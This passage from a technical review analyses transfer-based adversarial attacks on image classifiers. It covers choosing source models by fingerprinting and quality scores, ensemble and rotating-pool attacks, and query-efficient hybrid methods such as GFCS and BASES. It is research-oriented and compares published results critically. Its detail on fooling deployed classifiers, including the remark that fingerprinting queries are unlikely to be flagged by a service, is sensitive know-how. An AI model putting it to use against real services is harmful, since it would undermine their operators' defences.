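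The two versions of FiT can therefore disagree even though the two versions of quality never do in this example. The product in each version sets how much similarity makes up for a given amount of distortion, and Maho and colleagues do not derive either trade-off from a theory of transfer. An attacker could look for a better trade-off by treating each of their own models in turn as the target and checking which trade-off leads to the best choices of source model.

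### Results for a single source

The table gives average transferability scores for the 48 targets, again with sources from the target's own family excluded.

| How the attacker chooses | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| By success rate | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |
| Similarity alone | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Inverse quality alone | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Relative quality alone | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
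| FiT, inverse quality | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| FiT, relative quality | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Best source for each image | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

On the hypothetical target with a white-box mean of 0.2 and a black-box mean of 10, these scores for DI correspond to a mean distortion of 8.2 when choosing the source by similarity alone, 6.3 by quality alone and 6.1 by FiT, compared with 4.9 for the best source.

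Quality accounts for nearly all of the improvement over a random source. For DI, choosing by quality closes 79% of the gap between a random source and the best one, and needs no queries to the target. Adding similarity, which takes 200 queries, raises this to 82%. The gain in the transferability score is about 0.02 for DI and DWP, and 0.02 to 0.03 for TAIG.

A gain this small may not be real. Maho and colleagues report DI averages of 0.38 ± 0.15 and 0.40 ± 0.13 but do not define the margins. If these are standard deviations over the 48 targets, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gain. FiT does better with all three transfer methods, but the comparisons are not independent because they use the same photographs and targets. The team that invented FiT also produced all these results.

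Choosing by similarity alone does much better than choosing at random, so the target's answers contain useful information. They may add so little to quality because of how the experiment was set up. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer designed their method to recognise modified copies of a network, on the assumption that unrelated networks give statistically independent answers. The transfer experiment excluded networks related to the target, so the method had to rank networks that it was built to treat as equally unrelated. An attacker whose target might be a modified copy of a public network could gain far more from the target's answers. In the fingerprinting experiments, 100 queries were enough to identify the original network for 92.8% of modified copies when the method always had to give an answer.

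The comparison between similarity and quality is also not quite even, because selecting by similarity uses one source for all images, while selecting by quality can use a different source for each. Part of quality's advantage may come from choosing a source per image rather than from what it measures.

Photographs of a tram and a computer mouse illustrate the typical result. The source chosen with FiT needed distortions of 7.50 for the tram and 8.13 for the mouse, much closer to what the best source needed than to what a random one did. The published table lists the target itself, ConViT-base, as the source chosen for the mouse, which must be a mistake because the experiment excludes the target's whole family.

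### Why success rate is a poor guide

With all three methods, choosing the source by success rate gave worse results than choosing it at random. Maho and colleagues do not explain how they chose by success rate, but they list it among the measures of quality. The attacker therefore probably picks the source whose adversarial example fools the most of the attacker's own models at a fixed budget.

If so, two faults of the success rate could explain the result. Many sources may fool the same number of models, so the attacker has to pick among them arbitrarily. The success rate also ignores how badly a perturbation fails. Suppose one source fools 40 of 44 models and needs a distortion of 100 on the other four, while another fools 38 and needs 12 on the other six. The first source has the higher success rate, but the second has a much lower mean distortion, and the transferability score depends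 on the mean.

The evidence that choosing a source by success rate is worse than choosing at random is stronger for DWP than for DI. If the margins are standard deviations over targets, the difference of 0.42 for DWP is about three standard errors, while the difference of 0.05 for DI, which has a margin of ±0.39, is less than one.

### Choosing the attack method as well

The attacker can also compute FiT for every combination of source and attack method. Doing so with the three transfer methods and the four white-box attacks raised the average score to 0.48, from 0.40 with DI alone. This is the best result that Maho and colleagues report for a single source.

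Most of the added attacks perform poorly on their own. When the attacker chose the source with FiT but always used the same white-box attack, the average was −0.01 for PGD, −0.03 for I-FGSM, −0.06 for BP and −0.34 for DeepFool. These attacks can still help on images that need little distortion. Maho and colleagues do not report how often the attacker used each method, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from these attacks and how much from having TAIG and DWP available.

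The score of 0.48 is 0.17 below that of the best combination, whereas FiT with DI alone falls 0.12 short. Having more options improves the result but makes the best option harder to find.

The choice of source still matters a great deal for newer attacks. Wang and colleagues tested the transfer attack OPS at a budget of 16, with two ordinary networks as sources. OPS fooled a standard vision transformer on 65.0% of images with ResNet-50 as the source and on 92.8% with ConvNeXt-B. For a Swin transformer, the figures were 67.2% and 96.6%.

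### Cases where FiT can mislead

Similarity is the same in both directions, so FiT can reflect the difference in transfer between the two directions only through quality, which measures how well a source transfers on average. For instance, ConViT transfers unusually well to Twins, but this hardly affects its quality, which averages over dozens of other models. The similarity reflects it only if the two networks also make mistakes on the same photographs.

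The attacker could also use the 200 answers to find which models most resemble the target, and give those models more weight when averaging a perturbation's distortions. This might catch such cases, because a source that works well on those models would rank highly even if the source itself does not resemble the target. Maho and colleagues did not test this.

With the relative quality, the product can rank sources in the wrong order. For example, if two sources both have a relative quality of −0.6 and their similarities are 0.4 and 0.1, their FiT scores are −0.24 and −0.06, so the attacker would choose the one less similar to the target. This can affect the choice only when every candidate has a negative quality, because otherwise the attacker would choose a source with a positive score. Every quality may be negative when the images are difficult or the collection is small. The inverse quality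 avoids the problem because it is always positive.

Very low similarities cause a different problem, because ranking sources by a product depends on the ratios between their similarities. In the table above, two models that agree on 120 of 200 photographs have about four times the similarity of two models that agree on 110, but a difference of ten photographs could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of each count is about seven. If no source is much like the target, chance differences in similarity could outweigh a real difference in quality. This cannot have happened too often in the experiment, or FiT would have done worse than quality alone.

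Finally, a single unusual model can skew the quality, because both versions use the mean. Suppose an attacker has 45 models, one of them very robust, and tests each model's perturbation on the other 44. One source's perturbation needs a distortion of 5 on each of the 43 ordinary models and 100 on the robust one, for a mean of 7.2. Another's needs 6 on each ordinary model and 40 on the robust one, for a mean of 6.8. The attacker would choose the second source, although the first is better on every ordinary model. Using the median, or capping each distortion, would prevent this.

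### The cost in queries and computation

The attacker makes the 200 fingerprinting queries only once, so they matter less when there are more images to alter. For 100 images, they average two queries per image, and a line search adds about eight. The table compares the number of queries for DI with the average score. The row for trying every source uses the earlier estimate of about 80 queries per image, and its score assumes that the label changes only once along each line.

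| Strategy | Queries for 1 image | Queries for 100 images | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random source | 8 | 800 | −0.16 |
| Quality alone | 8 | 800 | 0.38 |
| FiT | 208 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Try all 45 sources on the target | about 80 | about 8,000 | about 0.52 |
| Best of three black-box attacks | 6,000 | 600,000 | 0 |

For one or two images, trying every source on the target takes fewer queries than FiT and should also give a better result. From three images onwards, FiT takes fewer. Of the strategies with a positive score, quality alone always takes the fewest queries, and its score is very close to FiT's.

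An attacker with 100 images might also have a better use for the extra two queries per image. After the line search for the source with the highest quality, they could test one perturbation each from the second- and third-ranked sources, slightly shorter than the one the search found. If either fools the target, the attacker has a better adversarial example. This doesn't require fingerprinting the target. Whether it would gain more than 0.02 is untested, but it uses the target's answers for the actual image, which similarity does not take into account.

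Fingerprinting has the advantage that its queries are harmless photographs. A service that checks for altered images, or for many near-identical queries in a row, could detect a line search but would be unlikely to flag 200 unrelated pictures.

The computation on the attacker's own machines is much larger. With 45 sources, the attacker has to run 45 attacks for each image and then test every perturbation on the 44 other models, which takes 1,980 line searches. Each search uses eight classifications, for a total of about 16,000 per image. A machine that classifies 1,000 images per second needs 16 seconds for these, plus the time for the attacks. Considering all seven attack methods multiplies both times by seven.

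The relative quality takes far more computation, because it also requires black-box and white-box attacks on each of the attacker's models. If the attacker follows the original protocol, with three black-box attacks of 2,000 queries each, that adds 270,000 classifications per image. The extra work seems pointless for single sources, where the relative quality gave slightly lower scores than the inverse quality.

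The number of line searches grows with the square of the number of models, so a smaller collection needs far fewer. Ten models require only 90 per image. Maho and colleagues report that quality already improves transfer significantly when the attacker has just a few models. They also found that the results stopped improving at 200 fingerprinting photographs.

### Targets unlike the attacker's models

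Nearly all of the attacker's models in the experiment had no defence, so a high-quality perturbation may still fail against an adversarially trained target.

*RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of attacks on defended models, found that ordinary sources did better than robust ones against a standard ResNet-50 by an average of 35.2 percentage points, while robust sources did better against robust targets by 6.4 points. The gain on robust targets is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the success rate. For instance, one attack on a very robust Swin-L succeeded on 8.16% of images with a robust source and on 0.53% with an ordinary one.

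By the same calculation, a robust source is the better choice on these averages only if the attacker is at least 85% sure that the target is robust. This is close to the thresholds of 78% and 80% that follow from Fenaux and colleagues' results.

A few queries could provide this confidence. In Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet tests, undefended targets mislabelled 58.2% of adversarial examples from an ordinary source, while defended targets mislabelled 30.0%. An attacker could submit 20 such examples and treat the target as undefended if it mislabels at least nine. If every target behaved like the average of its group, this rule would be right about nine times out of ten for both groups. Real targets vary more, so the attacker would need more queries for the same confidence. Even so, this test might be a better use of queries than fingerprinting with 200 ordinary photographs, which can reveal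 a defence only indirectly, through the pattern of mistakes.

Wang and colleagues suggest a way to choose a source without queries when the attacker knows what kind of defence the target has. They call a pixel value sensitive if the gradient there is larger than a small threshold, and recommend a source with few sensitive values. A source with many would spread the perturbation over places where it has no effect on the target.

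Wang and colleagues apply this idea to purifiers, defences that clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Adversarial examples made with one purifier as the source fooled systems with eight other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of 4. But the source and target systems used the same classifier, so the attacker knew a large part of the target exactly. They reply that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer, since examples made with weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. This suggests that the choice of purifier matters, but the 80.4% rate would probably be lower if the classifiers differed.

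### Choosing sources to test one's own model

A model's owner has the opposite problem of knowing the target but not which source an attacker will use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing the model against some sources that are similar to it and some that are not. Similar sources probably share many adversarial directions with the model, while dissimilar ones should reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

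The owner can measure similarity more directly than an attacker, since they can see inside both networks. Cox and Bunzel use centred kernel alignment (CKA). The owner runs both networks on the same set of images and, for each network, makes a table of how alike its internal responses are for every pair of images. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

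where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence. It is high if the pairs of images that one network treats as alike are also the pairs that the other treats as alike. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the fingerprint, it does not depend on how many mistakes the networks make, so it also works for very accurate models.

Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two test sources, and preferably at least five, with at least one from each group. They suggest a CKA of about 0.55 or more for the similar group and about 0.35 or less for the dissimilar group, based on earlier work in which most convolutional networks had a CKA between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45. Both thresholds are near the ends of that range, so an owner may find few ready-made networks that qualify. An owner could get a similar source by retraining a copy of the model with different random weights.

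The proposal includes no experiments, and the results for FiT give reason to doubt that similarity should be the main criterion. Maho and colleagues measured similarity differently, but they found it a much weaker guide to a good source than quality. A network such as PiT-small-dist, whose adversarial examples transferred well to every target, belongs in the test set whatever its CKA. A dissimilar source whose examples transfer badly to every target, such as DPN68b, would add little to the test and would make the target look safer than it is.

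An owner also has less need than an attacker to predict transfer, because they can measure it with line searches on their own model, limited only by computation. Testing 45 downloaded networks on 100 images takes 4,500 attacks and 4,500 line searches. CKA is more useful for narrowing down a collection of thousands of networks. The average over the tested sources understates the risk from an attacker who chooses well, so a better estimate is the smallest distortion that any source needs for each image.

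## Combining several source models and using the target's answers

An attacker who is unsure which source model is best can use an ensemble attack, which averages the outputs or losses of several source models and follows the gradient of the average. In the first ImageNet tests of transfer, in 2016, targeted examples worked reliably on a second network only when they were made this way.

### Why averaging gradients helps

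Splitting each model's gradient into a shared part and a private part, as before, shows why averaging helps. Let every gradient have length 1. If any two models' gradients have a cosine of $c$, the shared part has a squared length of $c$ and each private part has a squared length of $1-c$. Averaging $k$ sources leaves the shared part as it was, but the private parts largely cancel, and their squared length drops to $(1-c)/k$. The average therefore has a cosine with the target's gradient of

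$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/k}}.$$

With $c = 0.02$, the cosine is 0.020 for one source, 0.034 for three and 0.076 for twenty. A transfer attack needs a distortion of roughly the white-box distortion divided by the cosine, so on a target with a white-box distortion of 0.2 it would need 10 with one source, 5.9 with three and 2.6 with twenty. For small $c$, the cosine at first grows almost in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, but it can never exceed $\sqrt{c}$, here 0.14, because the target's gradient also has a private part that no source contains.

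Averaging also protects against a single bad source. If one of three directions is useless for a particular image, the other two still contribute. This matters a lot for the transferability score because a few very bad images can lower it substantially.

### Three sources instead of one

Maho and colleagues repeated their selection experiment with ensembles of three source models. The table compares the average transferability scores with those for a single source. The numbers in brackets are the mean distortions on the same hypothetical target as before, which has a white-box mean of 0.2 and a black-box mean of 10. "Chosen" means selected with FiT, using the inverse quality.

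| Transfer method | One random source | One chosen source | Three random sources | Three chosen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | −0.16 (11.6) | 0.40 (6.1) | 0.43 (5.8) | 0.64 (3.7) |
| TAIG | −0.12 (11.2) | 0.27 (7.4) | 0.40 (6.1) | 0.55 (4.6) |
| DWP | −0.72 (17.1) | 0.12 (8.8) | 0.02 (9.8) | 0.35 (6.6) |

Using three random sources instead of one reduces the mean distortion by a factor of 2.0 for DI, 1.8 for TAIG and 1.7 for DWP. The formula predicts a factor of about 1.7, so most of the gain could come from cancelling the parts private to each source.

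For DI, three random sources do about as well as one chosen source, since the difference of 0.03 is within the likely margin of error. For TAIG, they do clearly better. For DWP, they do worse, and their score of 0.02 only just matches the black-box reference. This is because DWP starts from a much higher distortion, which choosing one good source lowers by a factor of 1.9. Extra sources reduce DWP's distortion by nearly the same factor as they do for DI and TAIG.

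How the attacker chooses sources also matters more with DWP. Three sources chosen by similarity to the target score 0.05, and three chosen by success rate score 0.06, barely better than random. Three chosen by quality alone score 0.33. With DI the corresponding scores are 0.59, 0.53 and 0.62, so even a weak criterion works fairly well. Choosing by success rate was worse than random for a single source, but for three sources it is better than random with every method.

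Adding sources takes much less computation than selecting them. Three random sources triple the gradient computation, while selection by quality requires an attack on all 45 candidates. An attacker with little computing power is therefore better off using three random sources with DI or TAIG. An attacker with more can choose three sources by quality, which needs no fingerprinting queries. With DI, this scores 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the best single source for each image.

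Maho and colleagues tried much larger ensembles against one target, the small transformer XCiT nano. Twenty random sources scored 0.47, and three chosen with FiT scored 0.56. Adding random sources beyond about five brought negligible gains. The formula predicts that going from five sources to twenty should cut the distortion by more than 40%, so one of its assumptions must fail. Related networks may share some of their private components, which then don't cancel, or poor sources may worsen the average direction. The result covers only one target, and FiT could pick a different trio for each image, so the gap of 0.09 may not be typical.

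### Rotating through a large pool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, found larger gains from using more source models. Their selective ensemble attack draws a few sources at random from a pool at every step, so each step takes the same amount of computation however large the pool is. They used 20 convolutional networks as sources and attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The eight targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. The table gives average success rates for three underlying attacks.

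| Underlying attack | Four fixed sources | Four at a time, rotating | All 20 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| DI | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |

PGN searches for a region where the loss is high and flat. With MI, rotating the sources closes about three quarters of the gap between using four fixed sources and using all 20, with a fifth of the computation that all 20 require. In these experiments, MI added each new gradient to the sum of all earlier ones, and ten random draws of four cover about 18 of the 20 networks. The attack therefore averages over nearly the whole pool while using only four networks at each step.

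With four networks at a time, the success rate rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 and more slowly from 20 to 40. Yang and colleagues also tried learning which sources to draw. With two networks per step, this gave a success rate of 83.0%, slightly below the 83.5% for independent random draws. Random draws that avoided repeats, and so covered the whole pool evenly, did best at 85.5%.

The two studies compared different things, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of the XCiT result. Yang and colleagues' four fixed sources were not the best four for each image, so the experiment does not show that rotating sources would beat choosing them carefully. They also measured success at a budget of 16, which is often more than a single perturbation needs. Neither study measured the minimum distortion a rotating ensemble needs.

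Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, increased the pool to 64 sources. Their targets and sources were image encoders from CLIP-type models. They also set themselves a harder task, which was to find one universal perturbation that works on every image. At each step, the method ranks the encoders by

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

and uses the few with the highest scores. $R_i$ is a running average of how well encoder $i$ still resists the perturbation, $n_i$ is how often the method has used that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that are hard to fool, and the second favours those that the method has rarely tried. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way of dividing effort between options that look good and options that are still uncertain.

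With a budget of 12, a perturbation made on one encoder removed 48.4% of the accuracy of nine unseen encoders, averaged over eight data sets. Pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders raised this to 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. The first doubling added 4.4 percentage points and the second added 2.0, even though the larger pools also used more encoders per step.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the selection rule contributes. With the pool of 16 encoders, random draws reached 66.9%, a simpler rule that uses the same measure of resistance reached 69.0%, and the full rule reached 69.2%. They conclude that the measure of resistance contributes more than the sampling rule. But random draws achieve 18.5 of the 20.8 points that the full rule gains over a single encoder, so most of the improvement comes from having 16 encoders to draw from. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a random rotation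 is hard to beat.

### Sources similar to the target or different from each other

FiT favours sources that resemble the target, while methods with large pools look for sources that differ from one another. We can compare the two aims with a small extension of the formula above. If each of $k$ sources has a gradient cosine of $a$ with the target and $m$ with every other source, their average has a cosine with the target of

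$$a\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)m}}.$$

The result is proportional to $a$, the sources' similarity to the target. It falls as $m$, the similarity among the sources, rises, because components that the sources share with each other but not with the target do not cancel.

For example, three closely related sources with $a = 0.04$ and $m = 0.3$ give a cosine of 0.055, while three unrelated sources with $a = 0.03$ and $m = 0$ give 0.052. The related sources do slightly better because each is a third more similar to the target. With twenty sources of each kind, the unrelated ones give 0.134 and the related ones give 0.069. Diversity therefore matters more in a large ensemble, whereas the result of a small one depends mainly on how similar each source is to the target.

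Choosing sources that resemble the target conflicts less than it seems to with choosing sources that differ from each other. If two sources each have a cosine of 0.04 with the target, that resemblance accounts for a cosine of only about 0.0016 between them. But in practice, the sources that most resemble a target often come from one family and share other features that the target lacks. FiT ranks sources one at a time, so its top three could be near-duplicates. An attacker could avoid this by starting with the best source and then adding whichever one most improves the ensemble's results on the attacker's other models. Maho and colleagues did not test this method.

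Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They compared ensembles of four networks from a single family with an ensemble that mixed four families. The figures here are averages over six of the eight targets, because the other two were members of some ensembles. The mixed ensemble succeeded on 71.9% of images, the DenseNets on 69.9%, the DPNs on 67.4%, the ResNets on 65.6% and the VGGs on 55.2%. Mixing was only 2 points better than the best family, while the best family was almost 15 points better than the worst. An attacker who doesn't know which family is good still gains about 7 points on average by mixing families rather than picking one at random.

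Measurements of gradient similarity are less helpful. Yang and colleagues report average cosines of 0.006 between the gradients of sources used in the same step. When they rotated through four sources instead of using the same three, the success rate on the defended targets rose from 30.8% to 35.1%, and the cosine between successive steps fell from 0.0023 to 0.0022. The 0.0001 drop is far too small to support an explanation of the higher success rate, although they regard the two changes as consistent.

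Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, select sources by dissimilarity alone. They start with the two models whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity, then repeatedly add the model whose highest cosine similarity to any model already chosen is lowest. They argue that sources with very similar gradients add little variety, while sources with very different gradients pull the attack in conflicting directions. The selection rule addresses only the first problem, so they address the second by making the gradients perpendicular and equal in length before combining them. They designed surface patterns for vehicles to fool object detectors, so their results may not carry over to small perturbations of photographs. Their rule could also select a poor source like DPN68b if its gradients were unusual enough.

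### Letting the target's answers steer the attack

All the methods so far fix the direction before the attacker submits the altered image, while hybrid attacks use the target's answers to change it. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) started a query-based search from transfer examples that had failed. The search relied on the target's confidence scores. On small images of digits and objects, this saved more than 75% of the queries against ordinary targets. On ImageNet, transfer alone succeeded on 3.4% of targeted attempts, while the hybrid succeeded on nearly all.

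Suya and colleagues expected the idea to help with label-only attacks too, and the table of ensemble results suggests that it could. On the hypothetical target, three chosen sources need an average distortion of 3.7, while the label-only reference reaches 10 after 2,000 queries per attack. A label-only attack that begins at the transfer example would therefore start closer to the original than it normally finishes. It keeps only improvements, so it could not end up farther away, but how much closer it would get is untested.

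They also tried to steer the search with the source's gradients and found no benefit, because these were almost perpendicular to the target's. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) nevertheless uses such gradients in a very efficient attack called GFCS. GFCS takes a step along a source's gradient and checks the target's scores. If the step brings the target closer to a mistake, GFCS keeps it and computes a new gradient from the new point. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, then another source. If every source's gradient fails, it tries random combinations of the gradients of a source's class scores until one helps.

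A source model's gradient can be useful even when it is nearly perpendicular to the target's, because the attacker checks each step against the target and discards any that does not work. A cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients is also about eight times as large as a random direction would typically give. Lord and colleagues argue that earlier hybrid methods took steps that were too small. When they made one competing method's steps ten times longer, its median number of queries against VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15.

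The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on 2,000 images per target. The distortion could be up to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Target | Median queries, one source | Success, one source | Success, gradients only, one source | Success, gradients only, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 80.20% |

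The single source was ResNet-152, and the target from its own family took the fewest queries. Without the random combinations, attacks using one source's gradients often got stuck. Attacks using four sources rarely did, except against Inception-v3. Extra sources therefore help a steered attack for much the same reason they help an unsteered one, since another source can supply a useful direction when the first fails.

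*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduces BASES, which searches for the best weight to give each source model. It starts with equal weights on 20 sources, crafts one perturbation against the weighted ensemble and tests it on the target. If the attack fails, BASES raises the weight of one source in one trial and lowers it in another, crafting a new perturbation for each. It keeps whichever comes closer to succeeding, then moves on to the next source. The search needs very few queries because it adjusts only 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values.

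At a budget of 16, targeted attacks took an average of 3.0 queries against VGG-19, with a success rate of 95.9%. Against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, they took an average of 1.8 queries, with success rates of 99.4% and 99.7%. Much of this performance comes from the ensemble itself, since equal weights already succeeded on 54% of images at the first query against VGG-19. Untargeted attacks took an average of 1.2 queries, so the weights rarely needed adjusting.

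The sources included close relatives of all three targets, such as VGG-16 and VGG-13 for VGG-19, and two other DenseNets for DenseNet-121. Maho and colleagues excluded such relatives, which made their task harder. BASES may work largely by raising the weight of a relative, which would make it another way of finding the source most similar to the target.

Cai and colleagues also tested BASES on targets that return only a label. They ran the search on another network that gives scores, saved the perturbations, and submitted them to the target until one worked. The attacker uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop, not to guide the search. Nearly all attacks on five targets succeeded. Against a sixth, the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% to only 63%, although the sources included a smaller vision transformer. Each perturbation took about 18 seconds to craft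 with 20 sources, so the method saves queries but requires considerable computation.

### Comparing the query counts

The table separates queries the attacker makes once per target from those needed for each image. Rows with a transferability score use DI and measure the smallest distortion that works. The other rows report success within a fixed budget.

| Method | Queries per target | Queries per image | Information returned | Reported result |
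|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source by quality, 2023 | 0 | about 8 | label | score 0.38 |
| Three sources by quality, 2023 | 0 | about 8 | label | score 0.62 |
| One source by FiT, 2023 | 200 | about 8 | label | score 0.40 |
| Three sources by FiT, 2023 | 200 | about 8 | label | score 0.64 |
| Best of three black-box attacks, 2023 | 0 | 6,000 | label | score 0 |
| Selective ensemble attack with MI, 2025 | 0 | 0 | none | 88.4% success, budget 16 |
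| X-Transfer, 64 encoders, 2025 | 0 | 0 | none | 75.6% of accuracy lost, budget 12 |
| GFCS, one source, 2022 | 0 | median 4 to 18 | scores | 98.6% to 99.9% success, distortion 8 |
| BASES, untargeted, 2022 | 0 | mean 1.2 | scores | 99.8% to 100% success, budget 16 |
| BASES, targeted, 2022 | 0 | mean 1.8 to 3.0 | scores | 95.9% to 99.7% success, budget 16 |

Only the first five rows of the table are directly comparable, because they use the same targets, images and measure. FiT uses more queries than GFCS and BASES, but those two methods get far more information from each query because they see scores. A score changes with almost every small step, whereas a label seldom shows whether the step helped. An attacker who sees only labels cannot run GFCS as described. Lord and colleagues themselves call it controversial whether a real attacker would have both scores and a suitable source model,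 and they take no position.

GFCS and BASES also stop as soon as they succeed within the budget, whereas the line search in the first four rows goes on to shorten the perturbation. Comparable results would require adding a line search of about eight queries to each GFCS or BASES attack, which is more than the BASES attack itself uses.

The choice between mean and median also matters, because a few difficult images need very many queries. Lord and colleagues therefore report medians. Cai and colleagues ran GFCS with a limit of 500 queries and found averages of 14 to 16 queries for untargeted attacks and 76 to 101 for targeted ones. The untargeted averages are fairly close to Lord and colleagues' medians, but the target models and query limits differed, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from using means instead of medians.

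X-Transfer's percentage also differs from the others because it measures the accuracy lost on several data sets when one perturbation is applied to every image. The table therefore doesn't show that 64 encoders transfer less well than Yang and colleagues' 20 networks.

A fair comparison would give every method the same sources, none of them related to the target. The target would return only labels, and the test would measure mean distortion after a fixed number of queries. BASES would then have to replay saved perturbations. Three sources chosen by quality would be the natural baseline, since they come within 0.02 of FiT with no queries beyond the line search.
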